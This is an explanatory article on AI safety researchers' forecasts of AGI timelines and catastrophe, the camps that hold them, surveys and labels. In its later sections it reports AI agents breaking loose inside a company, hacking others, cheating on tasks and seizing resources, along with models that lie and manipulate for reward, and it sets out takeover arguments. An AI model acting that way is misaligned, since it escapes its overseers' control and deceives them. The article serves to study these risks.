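# Mainstream and contrarian views among AI safety researchers, and how far their forecasts can be trusted

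## What are AI safety researchers forecasting, and who are they?

AI safety research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could do severe harm and how people might prevent it. Some researchers build tests for dangerous abilities, some study how AI systems arrive at their outputs, and others work on law and policy. Many also make forecasts, because their plans depend on them. For example, a slow programme of basic theory makes much more sense if AI that rivals human scientists is forty years away than if it is two years away. The forecasts mostly concern when AI will become very capable and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe once it does, and researchers disagree widely about both.

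The AI safety community consists of the researchers, non-profits, laboratory teams and funders who work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. It is small, with about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025 by a rough count, up from about 400 in 2022. The count misses people who do safety work at organisations that don't use the term "AI safety".

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Forecasters fill in the details differently. One may mean a system that can do any job a person does from a laptop, and another a system that beats the best specialist in every field. The second is harder to build, so two people who agree about everything else can give dates years apart. *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) lists whether anyone can quantify "intelligence" at all among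 the fundamental points in dispute. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.

A timeline is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2060, and leaves the last 20% for later dates or never. The median is 2035, which is the year a newspaper will probably report. But the most likely year may be earlier, say 2031, because the first half of the probability falls within about a decade while the second half is spread over many. The same forecaster can therefore call 2031 the most likely year and also expect AGI around 2035.

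A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparably bad, permanent outcome. The term is common among AI safety researchers, but Bristow and colleagues note that people with all kinds of views have attacked it as subjective, alarmist and unscientific. It is also imprecise, because people often give the number without a deadline and without saying whether they are assuming that AGI will be built.

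An intelligence explosion is the rapid, self-reinforcing progress that would follow if AI systems did most of the work of improving AI. That work consists of designing experiments, writing code, running it on expensive chips and deciding what to try next. If AI systems could do nearly all of it, a company could run thousands of copies day and night. The copies would build a better system, which would do the next round of research faster. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes the possible result as many years of progress, at the current rate, within months. That result comes from some economic models. Under other assumptions, such as good ideas getting harder to find or experiments having to wait for chips, each round may bring less progress than the one before.

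A superforecaster is a person with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, such as whether two countries will sign a treaty within the year. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made the idea famous through forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters' records cover only questions that resolve soon enough to score.

### Soon is one claim, deadly is another

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are separate from estimates of how dangerous it will be, so someone who expects AGI later can be more worried about it. Suppose one forecaster, Ana, gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2035 and, if it arrives, a 2% chance of causing catastrophe. Another, Ben, gives it a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 and an 80% chance by the end of the century, but a 50% chance of causing catastrophe if it arrives. Ignoring any delay between arrival and harm, the chance of an AI catastrophe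 by 2035 is 1.8% on Ana's numbers and 10% on Ben's. By the end of the century, Ben's figure rises to 40%, while Ana's can't exceed 2%.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has changed its mind about both when smarter-than-human AI might arrive and how badly it might turn out, based on different evidence for each. In 2017, by its own account, trends in the funding and progress of AI projects made its leaders more concerned that such AI might arrive fairly soon. In 2020 they became pessimistic because work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want, was going too slowly to succeed in time. MIRI now calls human extinction the default outcome if companies build smarter-than-human AI before anyone solves alignment, but it does not say in what year this might happen.

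The phrase "in time" connects the two questions. Someone who thinks alignment is hard but solvable will worry more as the expected date gets closer, because less time remains to solve it. Someone who thinks the problem is trivial or hopeless has no such reason to adjust. A researcher's p(doom) may therefore change with their timeline, but neither can be inferred from the other.

### How the field grew

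Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within three years he had concluded that giving such an AI humane values would be a separate problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that. It changed its name to MIRI in 2013.

Yudkowsky's writing probably did as much for the field as the institute did. He and the economist Robin Hanson were the main authors of the group blog Overcoming Bias, and in March 2009, according to the EA Forum, he used his posts there as the first material for a new site, LessWrong. An old introduction to LessWrong describes it as an online community for the study of human rationality, or how to reason and decide better. The people who gathered around it make up the rationalist community, and they like to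 state their beliefs as explicit probabilities, such as p(doom). Many prominent AI safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays, and his very long Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them in, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Alignment researchers now publish and argue over their results on LessWrong, often before they reach any journal or conference.

Established academics came to the field by a different route. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, popularised the "paperclip maximizer" in a 2003 paper. In this thought experiment, a powerful AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. It does this without malice, because its goal leaves out what people care about. In August 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at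 the University of California, Berkeley. Russell gave the subject a respectability it had lacked, as he had co-written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which had become the standard textbook for AI students (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*). Even so, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently.

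Russell's centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016), announced that it was opening with a grant of about $5.6 million over five years from the Open Philanthropy Project. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, also supported MIRI under a programme on potential risks from advanced AI. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. GiveWell (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017. The organisation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, dates its first AI safety funding to 2015, seven years before ChatGPT (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

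Much of this money is connected to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. In its early days that largely meant malaria nets, deworming programmes and kidney donation. Coefficient Giving still chooses its causes by tests typical of the movement: how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much more money would help. AI, seen as a danger to everyone alive that almost nobody was working on, did well on the first two tests, and the movement took it up early. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, reports that effective altruists account for a small part of work on global health but dominate AI safety. Effective altruists and rationalists overlap a good deal, especially around San Francisco, but many AI safety researchers belong to neither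 group.

AI companies have employed safety researchers for most of this period. In the early 2010s, people who wanted to build highly intelligent systems for the benefit of humanity joined DeepMind, now part of Google, and similar organisations, which could offer more resources and research time than a university. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, later hired such researchers too. The gap in resources between universities and companies has since become enormous. Training a leading model in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars and took more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Transformer. From about 2022, as the companies turned their research into products, they also tightened control over what their staff could publish. Some researchers instead joined non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which work at roughly the speed of a company but have no product to sell.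 The field keeps attracting newcomers, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs them with experienced mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years.

### Neighbours who disagree

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the sharpest criticism came from other researchers who study the harms of AI, who objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and ignored damage the industry was already doing.

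Most outsiders know these critics as AI ethics researchers. They study bias, discrimination, the treatment of workers, concentrated power and environmental costs, and they tend to see the root problem as social, while AI safety researchers tend to see it as technical. Bristow and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to one difference in forecasts. People in AI safety generally think that if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems beyond all human control, while people in AI ethics think the chance of this is negligible in the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in their values. AI safety leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and AI ethics towards protecting those who already bear the heaviest burdens. They also disagree over the word "safety", since an innocent person jailed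 because of a biased police algorithm could fairly call that a safety failure.

This two-sided picture is a caricature, as Bristow and colleagues insist, and they describe it mainly to argue against it. Both groups doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously, and both support many of the same policy proposals. Individuals often hold a mix of views that fits neither stereotype.

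A very different group, best known as e/acc, wants AI development to go faster. The name is short for "effective accelerationism" and is a play on effective altruism. Accelerationists expect enormous benefits from powerful AI and regard delay as the real danger. They may agree with the most alarmed safety researchers about when powerful AI will arrive, but they disagree about what happens next. AI ethics researchers more often reject both the early dates and the predictions of catastrophe. Scepticism about AI safety forecasts can therefore refer to two nearly opposite views.

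### The organisations behind the numbers

Four younger organisations produce or collect many of the forecasts and measurements that people in this debate cite.

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, including how well they can do AI research. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano founded. Not all of its results point to fast progress. In a randomised trial, experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them.

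Epoch AI collects data on the inputs to AI, such as chips, computing power and investment, and tests new models. Volunteers began the work in 2021 and turned it into a non-profit after a successful 2022 paper on the computing power used to train AI models. Its *Making sense of AI* commits the organisation to neutrality between agendas. Epoch AI relies on donations and also does commissioned research for companies, non-profits and governments.

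The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, asks panels of experts and skilled forecasters for probabilities on long-range questions about AI, biological weapons and nuclear war. *About FRI* explains that the institute also develops ways to reward people for honest forecasts about the distant future. This is difficult because a forecaster may die before anyone can check the answer. In *Announcing the Forecasting Research Institute*, from December 2022, its founders call the early research on forecasting accuracy a proof of concept.

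The AI Futures Project is a small non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI. It publishes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. In the best known, *AI 2027*, AGI arrives by 2027 and AI takes over within a few years.

### The autumn of 2026

ChatGPT's success brought the subject to a wide public in 2023, and the tone became far more urgent in November 2026. Mother Jones collected statements from well-known figures in the field, including Kokotajlo's that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government.

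The most influential new evidence was a METR report of 5 November. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from the models. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed the most important data from the published version as commercially sensitive. OpenAI then released richer data about its own research. On a measure similar to METR's, it found only a small increase in the rate of progress, although its staff clearly found AI help valuable. Evidence from both companies now supports the claim that AI is speeding up AI research at least somewhat, but there is much less evidence that this will lead to explosive progress.

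Mother Jones describes the six-month scenario as an outlier even within the AI safety community, where the more common view is that the extreme risks are a few years away.

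## Who is called mainstream, who is called contrarian, and who decides?

Calling the six-month scenario an outlier, or calling any view contrarian, means comparing it with what a particular group believes. A view is mainstream if most members of a specified group, or its leading institutions, hold it at a specified time, and contrarian if it departs from that group's mainstream view at that time. Neither label implies that a view is true or false.

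Whether a view counts as mainstream or contrarian can depend on the date. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society for AI researchers, had a panel of experts review the worry that people might lose control of intelligent machines. According to Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the panel was sceptical overall of both an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, and associated the more radical views with futurists and science-fiction authors. By September 2026 OpenAI was predicting that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano adds in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that many researchers and leaders there and across the industry have expressed concern that rapid self-improvement is not consistent with safe development. Someone who took an intelligence explosion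 seriously throughout those years would have been on the fringe among the 2009 experts but in the mainstream of the AI industry by 2026, while holding the same view.

Whether a view counts as mainstream depends just as much on the group it is compared with. A researcher who expects AGI around 2050 would be unremarkable at a large machine-learning conference but unusual in many AI safety offices.

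### What machine-learning researchers believe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The survey defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

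Most respondents (77% in the results, 78% in the abstract) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Only 27% thought that existing methods can produce AGI. If the same people answered both questions about catastrophic risks, at least a fifth of them agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated, since 77% and 43% add up to 120%.

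Field describes two clusters of belief. The "AI as controllable tool" cluster includes the beliefs that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that AGI should come sooner. The "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster includes the beliefs that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field grouped answers rather than people, linking two answers when the correlation between them was at least 0.25. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so plenty of respondents will have mixed the two outlooks.

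Only 21% of the survey's respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. In fact, 37% knew at least a little about it, and the other 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it well were less likely to expect AIs without goals of their own (29% against 41%), and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. That may be right, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read the literature. Field also assigned respondents at random to read one of four short texts, including a piece by Stuart Russell on why alignment is hard, and their opinions barely changed. This result doesn't support Field's explanation, though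 reading one short text is a weak test of it.

The sample is much better for academics than for safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey, and probably only seven of them answered these questions, because their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh. People already interested in AI safety may also have been more willing to reply, which would inflate the 77%.

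### Dissent inside the AI safety community

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) conducted 17 long interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause an existential catastrophe, what might prevent one, and what mistakes the community had made. He found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected.

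In the standard story of catastrophe, a misaligned AI, meaning a capable system with goals its makers didn't intend, seizes control to achieve those goals. Seven interviewees accepted this story to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. One of the two, Alex Turner, thought a takeover was possible only if a person asked for it. Gillian Hadfield described a different disaster, in which nobody can trust AI systems to follow social and legal rules, so people stop relying on banks and courts and the economy collapses. Daniel Filan imagined AIs running an economy that no longer needs people, who end up confined to something like a wildlife reserve. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different.

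They criticised their own community more harshly than many outsiders do. Nine said it relied too much on long, abstract arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Eight called it too insular, and four said its members don't think enough for themselves. Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer to others without realising it.

McLean warns against treating the counts as votes, because if seven people supported a view, the other ten may not have brought it up. He also chose interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, which should turn up more dissent than a random sample. Nobody from MIRI was available, so one historically influential camp is missing. Every interviewee was at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk. The interviews therefore can't show what share of the community dissents, but they do show that respected people inside it reject some of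 what outsiders think it believes.

### Two views, four groups

The table below applies the definition to two views that people often call extreme: that AGI will arrive within ten years, and that an AI takeover is more likely than not. "Open" marks a cell that the evidence discussed here does not settle.

| Group | View | Around 2015 | Around 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning academics | AGI within ten years | Probably contrarian | Contrarian | Probably contrarian |
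| Machine-learning academics | AI takeover more likely than not | Probably contrarian | Probably contrarian | Probably contrarian |
| AI safety community | AGI within ten years | Open | Open | Probably mainstream |
| AI safety community | AI takeover more likely than not | Open | Open | Disputed |
| Main funders of AI safety | Either view | Open | Open | Open |
| The public | Either view | Open | Open | Open |

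For academics, the dates come from large surveys of machine-learning researchers. Field cites medians of 2060 and 2061, and McLean cites one of 2047, all more than ten years away. McLean also cites a median of 5% for the chance that human-level AI turns out "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The entries for 2015 are based on the sceptical panel of 2009 and on the assumption that academics did not expect AGI sooner in 2015 than in later surveys. The entries for 2026 are only probable, because the surveys are at least two years old and Field notes that the release of ChatGPT alone shifted opinions a good deal.

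Mother Jones found in late 2026 that the more common view in the AI safety community puts the extreme risks a few years away, which makes little sense unless very capable AI comes soon. Views on AI takeover are harder to classify as mainstream or contrarian. MIRI calls extinction the default outcome if alignment remains unsolved, while Nora Belrose, one of McLean's interviewees, put the chance of a takeover at around 1%. A researcher can also believe that takeover is the most likely route to disaster and still think disaster is unlikely.

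We can't infer funders' probabilities from their grants either. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety work in 2015, but a funder who put p(doom) at 5%, or expected AGI to be forty years away, could do the same if the stakes were high enough and the work neglected. Similarly, members of the public can fear AI without thinking a takeover is likely.

### Four criteria, and the people who break them

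People usually call someone a contrarian because of what they believe, how and where they publish, who employs them, and what policy they want, not because of survey results. These criteria agree for many researchers but conflict for some of the best known.

Paul Christiano is the clearest example. His employment record is about as established as the field allows. He was on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021 (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He then founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit parent. The Foundation introduced him by citing his government experience and gave him a seat on its safety and security committee, as well as a non-voting observer's place on the board of the commercial company. Axios described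 him similarly in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), but Ammon News ran the headline *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). The French site Clubic called him a "catastrophiste", roughly "doomsayer", in Rahmoune's *OpenAI : un chercheur catastrophiste sur l'avenir de l'IA rejoint le conseil d'administration* (2026). When Christiano took his government post two years earlier, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that people called him a *former* doomer.

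Christiano's own numbers fit none of these labels very well. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, much lower than the word "doomer" alone would suggest. He presents both figures as subjective beliefs, not as the output of a model. He is also less reassuring than people might expect from his board seat, since he thinks that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make the risk acceptable, that developers should slow down as necessary, and that countries need to coordinate.

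Geoffrey Hinton's standing is easily confused with how common his beliefs are. He is a Nobel laureate, and in 2024 he, Russell and many other academics published an article in *Science* on managing extreme risks from AI. By affiliation and venue, nobody in the field is more mainstream. The claim that AI could endanger civilisation is probably mainstream among machine-learning researchers too, given that 77% of Field's respondents wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. But a claim that catastrophe is *likely* would be contrarian among them, even if Hinton made it.

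Eliezer Yudkowsky is nearly the opposite case. He has published mostly in blog posts and forum essays and founded one of the oldest institutions in the field. McLean's interviewees counted him among the few leaders whose views others adopt too readily, and also complained that he is too confident things will go badly. He may well be the most influential person in a community where his level of pessimism is unusual. A view can therefore meet one half of the definition of "mainstream" but not the other, because a leading institution may hold a view that most members of the community don't.

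Which methods count as mainstream, like which beliefs, depends on the date. Jacob Steinhardt, whom Field quotes, distinguishes an "engineering" approach to AI safety, in which researchers start from problems in existing systems, from a "philosophy" approach, in which they reason about the limit of very advanced systems. MIRI's early theoretical work belongs to the philosophy side. Evan Hubinger defended that work to McLean because researchers then had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, though he now thinks the best work is empirical. Researchers who still do theoretical work use "mainstream alignment research" to mean what other people do, and some of them warn their colleagues against settling into the role of permanent outsider.

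Whether Daniel Kokotajlo's timeline is contrarian in 2026 depends on the group it is compared with. He looks like an outsider by affiliation and method, because he left OpenAI for a small non-profit and publishes scenarios instead of journal articles. But OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research by around March 2028, and his date for the intelligence explosion, 2027, is within about a year of that. These are different events, and automation may not lead to an explosion.

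Policy positions are also an unreliable way to sort researchers. Turner told McLean that he would prefer slower AI development but opposes a pause, because he thinks people demand one out of panic over unfounded threats. A list of people who oppose a pause would include both him and those who want AI developed as fast as possible.

The last case is Matthew Barnett, who has written more publicly than anyone else about a set of ideas associated with Epoch AI: long timelines, a gradual transition followed eventually by explosive growth, optimism about alignment, and worry about overregulation. Readers in the AI safety community treat him as a contrarian, but timelines like these are close to the average machine-learning researcher's. He has also argued that AI systems may deserve rights. This is less eccentric than it sounds, since 57% of Field's respondents agreed that some AIs, now or in the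 future, may have a welfare we should care about.

### A map of the field, and quarrels over its borders

Barnett also appears in a forum account that sorts people worried about AI into "intellectual scenes". One scene includes MIRI, LessWrong, the AI safety start-up Conjecture and the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI, which share a high p(doom) and want to pause or stop AI development. Another includes Redwood Research, METR, Anthropic and Constellation, a research centre where many safety researchers work. People in this scene develop safety techniques for the kind of AI that companies are already building, and cooperate with those companies to make the current path of development go as well as possible. A third includes Epoch AI and Mechanize, a start-up that shares many of Epoch's ideas.

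The account's author concedes that most people within each cluster disagree on many important questions, and other forum members thought the clusters were drawn wrongly. One objected to grouping Anthropic with Redwood and METR, saying that Anthropic as a whole takes the risk of misalignment much less seriously, and that Google DeepMind's safety team resembles Redwood and METR at least as closely as Anthropic's safety team does. Others disagreed about whether these were three clusters or one whose members differ more from each other than from their neighbours. Someone else pointed out that Epoch AI's ideas mostly come from discussions around MIRI and LessWrong, and that only the combination is new. Someone also complained that Epoch isn't a safety organisation.

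No data could settle this, since nobody in the exchange measured anything. But part of the trouble is that the clusters rest on different criteria. Members of the MIRI cluster share a belief and a demand. The cluster around Redwood is based more on method and a willingness to work with companies, and Epoch's is based on a workplace as well as a set of opinions. A researcher at METR with a p(doom) of 60% who wants a pause would belong to two of them. The clusters are still useful for guessing who reads whom and whose assumptions someone is likely to share, but they are a poor guide to what any one person will predict.

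### Labels that opponents choose

"Doomer" and "accelerationist" are the usual insults, and Field cites both as signs that the online debate has turned tribal. Some accelerationists use the name themselves. "Doomer" is vaguer, since it can refer to someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain or to someone who, like Christiano, puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% over three years.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected a longer list of what critics had called AI safety researchers and their ideas, including "luddite", "pseudoscientific", "technophobic" and "AI weenies". He also defined terms for doubters. An "AI risk skeptic" doubts the AI safety community's consensus about superintelligent AI, while an "AI risk denier" rejects any concern, even about systems already in use. He borrowed the language from disputes over climate change, and argues that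 denial could delay safeguards for AI as it delayed action on the climate. An "AI safety skeptic" accepts the risk but doubts that anyone can make advanced AI safe. This last term seems to fit Yampolskiy himself, who according to Field puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%.

The comparison with climate change depends on whose consensus counts. Yampolskiy argues that people who build AI aren't thereby experts on its safety, just as an expert on cement needn't know where to put the emergency exits. That point is fair, but people join the AI safety community largely because they are worried. Their agreement that there is something to worry about is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among climate scientists, who didn't have to believe in dangerous warming to enter the field. Yampolskiy grants that the evidence about future superintelligent systems is weaker, because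 nobody can test systems that don't exist yet. He reserves the milder word "skeptic" for people who doubt that evidence.

The AI safety and AI ethics camps have dismissive terms for each other's concerns. Critics from AI ethics have called the fear of extinction pseudo-religious, a fetish and "criti-hype", meaning criticism that helps advertise the product. Some use the acronym TESCREAL, which ties AI safety to seven overlapping movements from transhumanism to longtermism, and trace AI safety's concerns back to eugenics. Defenders reply that the acronym lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing an AI catastrophe would be worthwhile whatever else its advocates believed. AI safety researchers have dismissed concerns about bias and discrimination as "pet issues" or as arguments about status.

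Bristow and colleagues reject the two-sided picture behind these insults. They point out that people disagree about many separate questions, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful tasks, whether recent systems are a real step change, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic, and how much control anyone has over where technology goes. Even with yes-or-no answers, those four questions allow sixteen combinations of views, too many for two labels to describe. They also think the picture does harm by encouraging what political scientists call sorting, where people who hold one of a group's opinions feel pressure to adopt the rest. Sorted groups stereotype each other more easily and have fewer "surprising validators", people whose agreement carries weight with one side because everyone expected them to be on the other.

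Field's two clusters are compatible with this, because correlations as low as 0.25 leave room for many exceptions. One is Belrose, an AI safety researcher who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely. She told McLean that she was much more worried about a few people using AI to gain permanent control of wealth and power, to which she gave about a 5% chance. Her main fear would be familiar to anyone in AI ethics. She also wants companies to release their models openly, which many of her colleagues consider dangerous.

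## What does each camp predict, and on what reasoning?

You can't tell from a label like "doomer" how a person arrived at their forecast. Most well-known forecasts about advanced AI are close to one of five positions, which differ on how soon AI will overtake people and how dangerous that would be. Several people who hold these positions revised their estimates in November 2026, so even figures from that summer may be out of date.

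### Catastrophe is the default

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They give no date because they think the outcome is much easier to predict than the timing.

Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody writes a modern AI's behaviour line by line. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system scores well, and they can't read its goals off those numbers.
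2. Training an AI to succeed at long, difficult tasks makes it pursue goals persistently, because persistence is part of succeeding.
3. Its goals won't be the ones its makers had in mind. Evolution favoured people who had more children, yet people invented contraception.
4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials and without human interference, so a superintelligence would take what people need to live.
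5. People would lose the fight and get no second attempt. Researchers can practise on weaker systems, but their methods must work the first time on a system that could kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international agreement to stop anyone from building it.

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, object that nobody can test this argument. They argue that a theory of how training shapes goals should predict something about current AI systems. If it predicts only what a future superintelligence will do, friendly behaviour from today's models can never count against it, because later models might behave differently or today's might be pretending.

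Yudkowsky and Soares can point to the events of 2026 as a partial answer. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. Swarms of them coordinated to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. You would expect this from steps 2 and 4, but it supports step 3 much less, because an agent that cheats to get a high score is pursuing something close to what its training rewarded. Researchers with far lower estimates of the risk had also predicted this kind of cheating. The incidents don't show whether a much more capable system would have goals that are fatal to everyone.

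### Serious risk that engineering can reduce

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed on many points, including that AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He mainly disagreed with step 5. He accepted that researchers have to get alignment right the first time they build something that could take over, but argued that they can learn useful things beforehand by experimenting on weaker systems, which will show many of the same failures. He also expected AI to help scientists a great deal before it could overpower anyone. Some of that help could go into alignment, where checking a proposed solution may be easier than inventing one.

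Rohin Shah, who works on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, was more optimistic for similar reasons. In a 2019 interview he gave a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention, mainly because he expected people to fix problems as they came up. His figure predates ChatGPT, and the remaining 10% chance of things going wrong is large if that includes extinction. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, has also argued that the risk is serious but not inevitable. He has proposed fairly ordinary-sounding measures, such as having AI systems check each other's work and deliberately searching for situations in which a system misbehaves.

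Much of this reasoning isn't technical. Shah was partly predicting that companies would stop and repair a faulty system even when they could patch over the fault and carry on. MIRI's researchers expected companies to choose the patch. An economist or a sociologist might be better placed to judge how companies will behave than an expert on neural networks.

The position also depends on people having time to fix problems as they come up, which they may not have if an intelligence explosion squeezes years of progress into months. Christiano now makes this point himself. In his public Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, republished in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argued that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise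 the cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

When Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked for numbers in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, makes this sound more precise than it was. He put the risk significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed, and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. In the lectures, he called an eventual takeover something like a coin flip if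 people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. These figures are compatible because the 10% covers a single year and allows for some caution, while the coin-flip estimate has no time limit and assumes no caution. But 10% is more than double the 4% he gave for a very similar risk when he joined OpenAI's board that autumn.

To gain more time, Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft: "I think they should stop that right now." Security has to come first because a company that built a dangerous system and then tried to delay using it might find that China had stolen it, and after that nobody could slow down safely.

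Even with a pause, he isn't confident about the engineering. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and the remaining hope is that AI systems will work out a solution during the explosion. In *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), BetaKit reported his prediction that people would soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and would have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems. If he is right, that hope is uncomfortable because people would be least able to check the AI systems' help when they most needed it.

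### An intelligence explosion is near

Kokotajlo is associated with this position because of *AI 2027*, which he and his colleagues published in April 2025. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write it, summarises the plot in *Introducing AI 2027*. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially, which sets off an intelligence explosion that passes human level in the middle of the year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The US government turns the AI companies into something like defence contractors. China steals the leading American model and stays almost level, and an arms race follows. In one possible ending, described by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, the AIs kill everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels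 and data centres.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the authors chose the most likely continuation at each point. That is a sensible way to write a scenario, but the whole story can still be unlikely. If each of ten steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. So people who praise or mock the scenario as a single prediction are misreading it.

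The authors have also moved their dates both earlier and later. In January 2026 Antena 3, relaying *The Guardian*, reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and had set 2034 as its horizon for superintelligence. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published it. By August he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November he and his colleagues returned to a 2027 date.

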